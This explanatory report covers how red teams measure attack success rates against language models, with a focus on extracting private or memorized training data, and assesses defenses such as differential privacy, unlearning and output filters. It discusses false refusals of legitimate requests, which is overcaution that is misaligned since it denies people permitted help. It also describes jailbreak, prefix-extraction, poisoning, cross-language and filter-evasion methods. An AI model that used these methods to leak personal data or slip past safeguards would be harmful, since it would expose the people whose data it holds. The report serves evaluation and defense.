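A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. It usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets that a chosen judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. Most research on these rates concerns harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, but the same measurement problems affect tests for private data.

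### Prompts, records and people

Suppose a red team asks a chatbot for the phone numbers and home addresses of 50 people, using 10 prompts for each of the 100 records. Of the 1,000 prompts, 30 get a correct answer, and these answers cover six records belonging to five people. The success rate is 3% if the team counts prompts, 6% if it counts records and 10% if it counts people.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published attack success rates are the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that succeed. A goal might be getting one person's phone number, and a single success among many attempts is often enough to meet it.

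A rate also depends on which cases the researchers leave out. In September 2025, HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a contest in which players tried to make chatbots reveal planted secrets or misjudge a situation. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 213 entrants solved the easiest challenge, which was 42.3% of the 504 registered entrants and 98.2% of the 217 active ones. The second figure was bound to be high, because an entrant counted as active only after solving at least one challenge.

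The choice of passages can decide the result of a test for memorized text. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained by a method that limits the influence of any single example. Google ran the 50-token test on about a million passages, sampled evenly from different parts of the training data, and detected no memorization. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) instead tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. The model completed 7.6% of them exactly on the first try and 9.8% within five tries.

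Both results can be right because they measure different things. A random sample, in which most passages occur only once or twice, shows how much of the whole collection can be extracted, while repeated passages show how high the rate gets in the worst cases. Diwan and colleagues did not run the same test on unseen text, so the 7.6% may also include some text that the model could predict without having memorized it.

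They also gave the model 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names, and two of the outputs (1%) matched real people. This rate measures something different again, because the researchers counted a match with anyone rather than targeting a particular person. They could not confirm that the details were in the training data.

Papers define "attack success rate" differently. Wang and Asokan use the term for the share of training snippets that a model reproduces exactly. In *Gemini 2.5*, it is the share of 500 test scenarios in which malicious instructions made the model leak sensitive information.

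### Repeated attempts

Red teams can use the same formula for repeated attempts as extraction researchers do, provided that all *N* attempts are independent and have the same probability *p* of success:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose a chatbot complies with 2% of requests for a private record. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that it has complied at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The 87% compliance rate is the chance of getting an answer, and the answer may be invented. Suppose the model has memorized 5% of the records and, whenever it complies, gives the true record if it has memorized it and makes one up if it hasn't. The attacker then recovers 0.05 × 0.87, or about 4% of the records. More attempts would push the compliance rate toward 100%, but the attacker could never recover more than 5% of the records.

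Real attempts are often not independent. A chatbot that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer to the same prompt 100 times, so the extra attempts add nothing. In a single conversation, an early refusal stays in the model's input and can make further refusals more likely. A provider may also suspend an account after repeated suspicious requests. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts.

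Targets also differ in difficulty, so putting an average *p* into the formula usually gives too high a success rate. If half the targets have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but attacks will succeed on only 49% of targets within 100 attempts. If the model always complies for 2% of the targets and never for the others, the rate stays at 2% regardless of the number of attempts.

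Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2, varying how randomly the model chose its tokens, and collected 49 replies to each request at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 replies rose as sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it gave a small chance to many others that previously had almost none, and those chances added up over 49 tries.

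### How judges change the score

The simplest automated judge searches a reply for common refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a classifier trained on human preferences between answers and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was. They tested eight attacks on three open models, with 50 harmful requests per model. The table gives the average success rate over the three models for four of the attacks and for plain requests.

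| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to two of the judges and the worst according to the language model. The researchers read 50 of the translation replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal, but they didn't help the attacker. The classifier isn't simply more lenient than the language model, because it rejected every reply to the nested-fiction attack.

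A judge's mistakes can also create a false difference between two systems. If the true success rate is *α*, the judge will report on average

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures on one system, but recognizes 90% and wrongly accepts 30% on the other.

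False positives become more likely as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 failed replies. A red team that reports the best of many replies therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a team that tests a single reply.

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 plain requests 100 times each and found a large gap between judges. With one reply per request, the success rate had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 replies, it was 100% by the refusal-phrase method, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. A rough manual check gave about 42%. Repetition alone evidently produced some harmful answers from a model that refused at first, but many of the apparent successes were incoherent text.

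### Judging whether a reply discloses private information

Privacy disclosures are harder to judge than refusals because they can be partial, encoded or fictional. In October 2026, Nakka and colleagues published a comparison of automated judges of such disclosures. They used replies from the experiment described earlier, which covered 70 kinds of personal information, 50 people and 55 jailbreak strategies. In that experiment, the researchers sent 25,000 prompts to each of five models, including two modified to refuse less often, and received 125,000 replies.

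Some of the judges were guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe and often serve as filters on chatbots. Others were general language models instructed to look for privacy leaks. The researchers compared the judges' labels with human labels for a sample of 350 replies, 218 of which were disclosures according to the human labels.

Simple agreement with the humans can be misleading. A judge that called every reply a disclosure would agree with them 62% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

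$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which the judge and the humans agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The judge that always answers "disclosure" has a kappa of 0.

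| Judge | Agreement with humans | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.022 |
| Best guard model | 69.2% | 0.343 |
| Majority of 5 language models | 70.4% | 0.336 |
| Best single language model | 80.3% | 0.599 |
| Tool-using agent, smaller model | 81.1% | 0.626 |
| Tool-using agent, stronger model | 85.4% | 0.708 |

Majority voting did not help. The guard models as a group did slightly worse than chance, probably because many of them screen for harmful content in general, and a reply can be harmful without revealing anything about a person. The five language models together did worse than the best one alone.

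The agent, PrivacyEvalClaw, is a language model that can use 33 tools before it decides, including other judges, programs that decode hidden text and detectors for personal data. It had the highest agreement with the humans, but when running on the smaller model it beat the best single judge by less than one percentage point. It cost about 2.6 cents per reply, compared with 0.2 cents for the same smaller model without tools. At those prices, judging all 125,000 replies would cost about $3,300 instead of $220.

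It is not clear how much each tool adds. When another AI judge compared only the quality of the final verdicts, it preferred an agent without guard models to the full agent in 34% of cases, and the full agent in 24%. The full agent did better when the judge also considered how thoroughly each agent had investigated.

One encoded reply shows why judges disagree. A prompt asked for someone's taxpayer number in encoded form, and the reply decoded to a phrase about Aladdin. One guard model incorrectly decoded it as a nine-digit number and reported a leak. Another counted any encoded version of the number as a disclosure, without decoding the reply. A decoding program would prevent both mistakes, but it would not settle disagreements about definitions, such as whether advice on how to find someone's address counts as a leak.

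The scores in this test measure apparent disclosure, not how much real data the models revealed. The judges saw only the prompt and the reply, not the true record, and to the researchers' knowledge, the details the researchers asked for were never in the Enron emails. If a model makes up a passport number and presents it as real, a good judge in this study should still report a disclosure of private information. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a judge could detect recovered training data.

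### Why rates from different studies are hard to compare

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Comparisons of jailbreaks often make a mistake equivalent to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

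Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, while an established method succeeded on 31%. But their method sampled 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while the established method sampled only one. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 replies would succeed about 98% of the time.

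Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with very random sampling. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier evaluation that allowed about the same number of attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two tests used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but a jailbreak that needs 50 attempts should at least beat a plain request repeated 50 times.

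The number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks on the model Vicuna, repeated rewording initially beat nested fiction by 64% to 32%, but rewording could generate up to 25 replies per request, while nested fiction had one. When the researchers allowed each method up to five, nested fiction won by 66% to 16%. This change also reduced the number of separate searches rewording could run, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

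The requests used in a test may not match the claim the test is meant to support. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 10 supposedly forbidden requests about political activity and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A privacy test has the same flaw if it counts a company's public switchboard number as a leak.

A report has to define success and specify whether the percentage is of replies or goals before its rate can be compared with others. Nguyen and colleagues also ask for the limit on attempts, the stopping rule, any help from other models, and the judge's version and instructions. Red teams should include results for a plain request given the same number of attempts, and should check the judge against human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues want red teams to do that check separately for each system and each attack, because a judge's overall accuracy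 can hide differences that distort a comparison.

### Training text in ordinary output

An attack success rate measures how often a model reproduces training text when someone tries to extract it, not how often it does so for people who aren't trying. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured both rates in three base models whose training data is public. Comma and OLMo 3 32B were trained mainly on English text, and DFM Decoder is Comma with further training, mostly in Danish. The researchers tested DFM Decoder separately against its English and Danish data, which gave four combinations of model and data.

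The researchers ran a prefix attack on each model with 50-token openings. They also tried everyday sentences, sentences from unseen sources that resembled the training data, a single common word, and no prompt. They removed any sentence that appeared in full in the training data. In each setting, they generated 10,000 outputs per combination and used a program to search all the training data for matches.

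The table shows how often the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The ranges cover the four combinations. The last column shows the rate for 10 outputs that the repeated-attempts formula predicts from the average rate for one output.

| Prompt | Share of outputs | Share of prompts with a match in 10 outputs | Prediction for 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% | 4–9% |
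| Sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% | 13–25% |
| Opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% | 61–77% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The formula works fairly well for everyday sentences but badly for prefix attacks, where it predicts about two or more times the true rate. Some prefixes probably lead to training text nearly every time, while most others rarely do, so repeated attempts with the same prefix add much less than the formula predicts.

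Prompts made of ordinary sentences produced far less training text than prefix attacks did. With no prompt, however, the models copied about as much as they did under a prefix attack, or more, in three of the four combinations. The exception was DFM Decoder measured against its English data, because it mostly wrote in Danish without a prompt.

Barmina and colleagues summarize such comparisons with a ratio:

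$$\frac{f_p}{f_p+f_c}$$

Here *f*ₚ is the amount of copying without an attack and *f*꜀ is the amount under a prefix attack. A ratio of 0.5 means the two amounts are equal, and a lower ratio means the attack produces more copying. OLMo 3 copied at least 50 tokens in 41.4% of its outputs with no prompt and in 9.0% under a prefix attack, so its ratio was about 0.82. For ordinary sentences, the ratios ranged from 0.017 to 0.201 on a measure of near-verbatim copying.

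The ratio does not measure how much a model copies. It is 0.5 whether the rates in the two settings are both 0.1% or both 40%, so the researchers recommend reporting the two rates alongside it.

Much of the text copied without a prompt was boilerplate. In a sample of 100 matches per model, mostly the longest ones, about half of Comma's were licenses and code, and 72 of OLMo 3's were code or coding exercises. Many of DFM Decoder's Danish matches were formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Boilerplate does not explain all of the copying, since Comma also reproduced passages that occur only once in the training data. It did so in 6.6% of its outputs without a prompt, compared with 5.1% under a prefix attack.

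The study's success rates also depend on which text counts as a successful extraction. Under prefix attacks, Comma reproduced some training text in 13.6% of outputs, but the true continuation of the document it was given in only 2.15%. An auditor measuring how much training text leaks would use the higher figure, while someone worried about a particular document would use the lower one.

These results may not apply to chatbots, because the researchers tested only base models. They also used ordinary sentences instead of real user requests, which might name a book or its author and so make copying more likely.

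### A worked reporting template

This invented example shows what a comparable report on a privacy attack could contain. A red team tests whether a chatbot reveals phone numbers from its training data.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker access | An ordinary paid account, with no token probabilities and with web search and stored notes turned off |
| Targets | 1,000 people whose numbers were in the training data; the attacker knows each person's name and employer |
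| Attempts | 20 per person in separate conversations, for a total of 20,000 |
| Judge | An exact match with the true number in any of the 20 replies; a language model also counts apparent disclosures, with its agreement with human labels reported |
| Controls | The same prompts for 1,000 similar people whose numbers were not in the training data, and 20 plain requests for each target |
| Results | Apparent disclosures for 870 people; correct numbers for 34 targets and 4 control people |
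| Confirmed records | 34 correct numbers, of which about 30 are attributable to training |
| Cost per record | $300 for the attack, or about $10 for each of the 30 |

The model gave a correct number for only 3.4% of the targets, although a headline saying that the attack succeeded for 87% of people would also be accurate. Judging by the control group, about 0.4 percentage points of the 3.4% came from guessing or other sources. The entry for plain requests would show how many of the 34 numbers the red team could have obtained without a jailbreak.

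A real attacker would pay more because they could not tell which of the 870 answers were right. If checking each answer cost $1, the total would rise from $300 to $1,170, or $39 per record.

Controls matter even when the judge checks for exact text. Cooper and colleagues tried a version of the "repeat after me" example on OLMo 2, with the target passage in the prompt. The model reproduced 70.1% of the passages from its training data, but also 70.6% of passages that were not in that data.

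### What developers publish about memorization

Developers can run much better tests than outsiders because they have the training data. Google published memorization tests for several earlier generations of its open Gemma models, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026), which covers the latest generation, contains no memorization rate. The table compares that report with four earlier ones, including *Gemma 2* (2024), the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Apertus* (2025), which covers a family of open Swiss models.

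| Report | Text tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2* | Training passages | Earlier models | Less than 0.1% memorized |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Passages sampled evenly across the training data | Earlier Google models | Much less memorized than in earlier models |
| *Apertus* | Book passages planted in the training data up to 128 times | Unrelated book passages | No memorization detected |
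| *VaultGemma* | About a million training passages | Other Gemma models | No memorization detected |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | None | None | None |

For Gemma 3, Google used the 50-token test but also counted a continuation as approximately memorized if it differed from the original by at most 10%. The approximate rate was on average about 24 times the exact rate, so readers could judge the model very differently depending on which rate they see.

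Google also ran a program over the memorized outputs to find personal information. It found lower-severity personal information in 0.00026% of Gemma 2's memorized text and none in Gemma 3's. The program tends to flag too much, so it probably missed little in these outputs. But the outputs came from an even sample of the training data, and the test didn't try to recover any particular person's details.

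The *Apertus* test has the best control. It planted passages in the training data a known number of times, gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of the preceding text, and compared the outputs with both the planted passages and unrelated ones from the same library of old books. The outputs overlapped with both about equally, even for passages repeated 128 times in training. This is good evidence that the models did not reproduce the planted texts, but the test did not cover personal data or the aligned chatbots that most people use.

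For Gemma 4, Google says it filtered the training data to reduce the risk of "recitation" and to remove certain personal information. It also tested the models for harmful content without safety filters and reports few policy violations. None of this shows how much training text the models reproduce. Google listed revealing personal information among the content it aims to prevent for Gemma 3, but not for Gemma 4.

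The earlier Gemma reports specify the targets and the exact-match judge that the template calls for, but they omit a control group of unseen text and the cost per record. Google could fill most of these gaps for Gemma 4 with little effort, because it can confirm a recovered record by searching its own training data.

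## What each layer of protection stops

Deduplication, removal of personal data, differential privacy and unlearning are meant to limit memorization. Refusal training, classifiers and matching filters are meant to keep text the model has already memorized out of its output.

Preventing memorization protects against both direct extraction and contextual manipulation, because no prompt can extract a phone number that the model has not memorized. But developers have to do most of this work before or during training, when they may not know which text is sensitive. They can add a filter to a finished system at any time, but the memorized text stays in the weights.

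### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text most readily, so many developers remove copies from the training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, described two ways to do this. One program looks for any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document and deletes the extra copy. Another looks for whole documents that are nearly the same, such as two airline advertisements that differ only in the names of the cities. It treats each document as a set of five-token sequences and measures how much the sets overlap:

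$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the program gives each document a short fingerprint and examines only pairs whose fingerprints partly match. For a pair with overlap *s*, the chance of examination is

$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

This is about 99.5% for an overlap of 0.8 and 0.04% for an overlap of 0.5, so the program spends nearly all its time on likely duplicates.

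The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a collection of web pages, with and without its duplicates, and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. With the duplicates, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After either kind of deduplication, the figure was below 0.2%. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

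Deduplication works less well on heavily repeated text. Carlini and colleagues ran a prefix attack on the same models. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, removing exact duplicates cut the completion rate from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages that occurred more than about 100 times, it made no difference, perhaps because the deduplication programs missed some copies.

Deduplication also misses short details. If 50 different web pages list the same phone number, all 50 copies remain, because the pages are not duplicates and the number is far shorter than the 50-token threshold. A model can also memorize text that occurs only once. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to protect passwords or medical records.

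### Removing personal data before training

Developers can delete personal data from the training text or replace it with placeholders. A program can find most email addresses and phone numbers by their format. Street addresses and medical details are harder to find because people write them in many ways.

Cleaning will always miss some personal data in a collection of trillions of tokens. A program that found 99% of 10 million phone numbers would leave 100,000. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of cleaning scales poorly to huge, uncurated collections. Cleaning can also remove useful information, since a helpline's number has the same format as a private one.

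Google filtered certain personal information out of the training data for Gemma 2 and reused the same filters for VaultGemma. Google found no personal information in the text that Gemma 3 had memorized, but it is hard to tell how much filtering helped because newer Gemma models also memorize less text of every kind. *VaultGemma* attributes this broader decline to changes in the models' design and training. Measuring the filters' effect would require training the same model on unfiltered data.

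### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one piece of its training data, whether or not anyone knows that the piece is sensitive. Let *M* be a training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ only in one unit, such as a single document. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of outcomes *S*,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

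A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The other term, *δ* (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the main limit.

For VaultGemma, *ε* is at most 2 and *δ* is about 10⁻¹⁰. Since *e*² is about 7.4, including a unit in the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. If a model trained without a certain unit would print someone's phone number with a probability of one in a million, training with that unit could raise the probability to at most about 7.4 in a million. The limit applies to jailbreaks, fine-tuning and attacks that nobody has invented yet, because an attacker can't use the finished model to recover information that training left out.

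To get this guarantee, the developer caps how far each example can move the weights in one training step, then adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the effect of any single example, but the effect is still detectable when thousands of examples move the weights in the same direction.

#### What the guarantee protects

The unit of protection matters as much as *ε*. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can hold several short documents or part of a long one. If a phone number appears in *k* sequences, its limit uses *kε* instead of *ε*. With five sequences, the factor is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the one-in-a-million chance could rise to about 2.2%. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. With seven sequences, the limit in this example exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the chance.

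These are worst cases, but they help explain why Diwan and colleagues could extract text from VaultGemma even though Google's own test detected no memorization. Diwan and colleagues tested repeated passages, for which the guarantee is weakest.

A company can also limit differential privacy to the stage where it fine-tunes a model on its own records. This protects those records but not text the model memorized in its original training, so calling such a model private can mislead people.

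#### What it costs

VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, correctly answered 39.8%. Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how differential privacy affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles too recent to be in its original training data, had it write articles on the same topics, and counted the claims that the real articles supported.

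| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, *ε* = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, *ε* = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the improvement, and all of it for the AI articles at *ε* = 8. The models wrote false statements in place of the facts they had failed to learn, rather than omitting them. A language model did the counting, but human readers found the same pattern in a sample of the AI articles.

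Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong answers more likely. They also found that a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. This drawback is hard to avoid because the training procedure treats a harmless fact that appears once the same way as a phone number that appears once.

### Extraction reported despite private training

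*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) appears to show that differential privacy can fail. It considers an attacker who wants a secret from someone else's record, such as a Social Security number, and who can add data to the training set but can't see the record. The added data made models memorize the secret far more strongly. Llama 2 7B gave a probability above 50% to none of 100 invented secrets without the attack, and to all 100 with it.

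When trained with differential privacy, GPT-2 Small did not produce the secret at any noise level. The researchers then used the model's probabilities to rank a list of candidate numbers and checked whether the true one ranked near the top. They conclude that this method gets around differential privacy, but their results support only a much weaker claim.

| *ε* | True number's place in the ranking | Average prediction error (loss) |
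|---|---|---|
| 10 | Top 100 | 4.81 |
| 100 | Top 100 | 4.01 |
| 500 | Top 50 | 3.76 |
| Infinite, most noise | Top 5 | 3.20 |
| Infinite, less noise | First | 1.90 |
| Infinite, least noise | First | 0.71 |

The true number came first only in the runs with an infinite *ε*, which gives no guarantee. An *ε* of 100 is hardly better, because it allows an outcome to become about 10⁴³ times as likely. Only the first row has even a modest guarantee. In that row, the true number scored below the average of the false candidates, so its place in the top 100 is weak evidence of a leak. The test also used only one secret.

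Differential privacy's limit holds whatever else is in the training set, including data an attacker planted. Al Mamun and colleagues showed that a little noise is not enough to make training private, a warning to anyone who adds noise without calculating *ε*.

Their argument that privacy protection degrades the model is stronger. At *ε* = 10, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among about 120 equally likely ones, compared with two at the lowest noise level. At this small scale, meaningful privacy protection made the model unusable. Google got a usable model at *ε* = 2 partly by averaging over roughly 518,000 sequences in each training step, which few developers can afford.

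### Unlearning and model editing

If a developer discovers after training that a model has memorized text it shouldn't have, the surest remedy is to train a new model without that text, but this is usually too expensive. Unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. The simplest method runs training in reverse to make the text less probable. Model editing is narrower and changes the weights that seem to hold one particular fact.

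Both can damage the rest of the model. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) compared seven ways of removing facts about fictional authors from three models. Reversed training on its own reduced the models' general usefulness score to zero. Only Lizzo and Heck's own method passed a standard test in English, which checks whether a model's answers can be statistically distinguished from those of a model that never learned the facts. Their method also kept nearly all of the models' usefulness.

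#### Facts that survive in another language

Passing that test in English does not mean the facts are gone. After Lizzo and Heck removed them in English, Llama 3 also passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but it failed in Hindi written in its own script. Removing the facts in Hindi worked even less consistently in the other languages. (A failure here means that the model still behaves as if it had some trace of the facts, not that it will recite them.)

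Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested 174 combinations of language and script. They measured how much access to a fact remained with

$$R=\frac{p_U-p_O}{p_F-p_O}$$

where *p* is the probability of the correct answer, averaged per token, in the model after unlearning (*U*), before unlearning (*F*), and in a comparison model that never learned the fact (*O*). If these are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, then *R* is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, so 25% of the access remains. The researchers taught each model the facts in one language, removed them in the same language, and then asked about them in others.

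| Unlearning method | Removed in the original language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

GradDiff looks best, but it often lowered the correct answer below its level in the comparison model when both the question and answer were in another language. Some of its apparent advantage may therefore come from removing too much.

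Changing the alphabet of a question can be enough to recover a fact that was removed from a model. In one example, the researchers removed a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, and the score for the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in Hindi script, the score had fallen only from 0.984 to 0.955.

The gap can be larger when a model has learned the same facts in several languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning the facts in English lowered the model's score by 93 points in English, but by only 9 in Chinese and 4 in Russian. This is less surprising than the Hindi result, because the model had seen the facts separately in each language.

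Model editing has a similar weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which an edit to facts about "cheese" did not carry over to "fromage".

Lizzo and Heck found a likely reason. Part of what a model stores about a fact seems to be shared across all its languages, and part seems specific to one language. Removing the shared part made the model forget the fact in every language they tested, whereas removing a language-specific part mostly affected that language. Nazare and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that existing methods often miss the shared part, which may be why translated prompts can still extract phone numbers memorized in English.

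A developer could repeat the removal in every language, but Skow and colleagues found that this did more damage to facts the model was supposed to keep. They propose removing the information in only a few languages, chosen because the effects are likely to spread to others. Compared with an ordinary selection of languages, this reduced access in the remaining languages by 7.8% to 27.3% but did not eliminate it.

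Nearly all this evidence comes from facts, most of them invented, that researchers had recently added by fine-tuning. A phone number that a model learned in its original training may be easier or harder to remove.

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training gives an attacker more work. Ahmed and colleagues needed thousands of attempts to jailbreak GPT-4.1. But a program can easily make that many attempts, and an attacker with fine-tuning access can train the refusals away.

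Giarrusso and colleagues point out that many classifiers check for categories of harmful content rather than attempts to manipulate the model, so they have little to detect in the early steps of a gradual attack.

Classifiers are also not very good at recognizing private information in replies. Nakka and colleagues compared 12 classifiers with human reviewers, and the best one scored only about seven percentage points higher than it would have by labeling every reply a disclosure.

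### Filters that match protected text

A matching filter compares the output with a collection of protected text and blocks anything that appears in both. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had one that blocked suggestions if about 150 characters matched public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that this filter missed a lot of memorized code. When a prompt led Copilot to write in a slightly different style, it reproduced the code with superficial changes and the filter didn't block it. Copilot sometimes made small spelling or spacing errors without such a prompt, and these also got the code past the filter.

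GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so the researchers built one that blocks every exact match. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data, and if so, the model has to choose another. The check uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't there. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, the table took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only repeated sequences and 40.5 gigabytes when it held every sequence.

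The filter made outputs much less similar to the training text at every model size tested. But some models reproduced the original with one token changed after every ten or so, and a reader would still call the result a copy.

A filter that blocks shorter matches would catch more copies, but also more ordinary text. If a model reproduces a 50-token passage with five tokens changed, the 45 unchanged tokens form at most six runs, so at least one run has eight or more tokens. A filter for eight-token matches would catch the passage, while a filter for ten-token matches might not. But many ordinary phrases are eight tokens long, and Ippolito and colleagues warn that even a ten-token filter catches some ordinary phrases.

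Ippolito and colleagues call exact matching necessary but not sufficient. It stops accidental copying and the simplest attacks, and it forces an attacker to find a way to alter the text. How much that helps depends on what the attacker wants. A novel is still readable with a few words changed, but one wrong character makes a password worthless unless the attacker can work out what changed.

For personal data, the operator also needs a list of the details to block, which is itself sensitive. A phone number can be shorter than ten tokens, so a filter designed for long passages may miss it when the surrounding words differ.

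### False refusals

Every output protection sometimes blocks a legitimate request, such as one for a company's public phone number or a quotation from a book that is out of copyright. For example, a chatbot protects nobody by refusing to continue *Frankenstein*, which was among the books that Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are extraction attempts, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of everything else. It blocks 950 attacks and 9,990 legitimate requests. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1%, it would still block 999 legitimate requests, slightly more than the 950 attacks.

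Rates of refusal for legitimate requests are harder to find. Claude v1.3's refusal of a harmless role-play request, mentioned earlier, was a single case from 2023. Studies of extraction mostly count leaks. Unless we also know how many legitimate requests for contact details and quotations current chatbots refuse, a lower leak rate could mean a better safeguard or just a less helpful chatbot.

### Comparing the layers

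| Layer | What the developer needs to know in advance | Attacks it addresses | Measured effect | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Nothing about which text is sensitive | Both families | Copied tokens in unprompted output fell from 1.9% to under 0.2% (2021) | Text that occurs once, and short details repeated on different pages |
| Removing personal data | What personal data looks like | Both families | Not separated from other changes in Google's tests | Details the program doesn't recognize |
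| Differential privacy | Which unit to protect | Both families | No memorization detected in about a million passages (2025) | Details repeated across many units, and lower accuracy |
| Unlearning and editing | The fact or text to remove | Both families, if removal is complete | 97–100% removed in one language, but only 18–71% of other languages reached 90% (2026) | Other languages, scripts and wordings |
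| Refusal training | Which kinds of request to refuse | Mainly direct requests | 258 and 5,179 attempts to start a novel on two models (2025) | Disguised requests, repeated attempts and fine-tuning |
| Classifiers | Which kinds of content to block | Both families, if one message or reply gives the attack away | Best of 12 agreed with people on 69.2% of replies (2026) | Gradual conversations and encoded text |
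| Matching filters | The protected text itself | Both families, if the copy is exact | Blocked every exact match of ten tokens or more in the stored text (2022) | Near-verbatim copies and short details |

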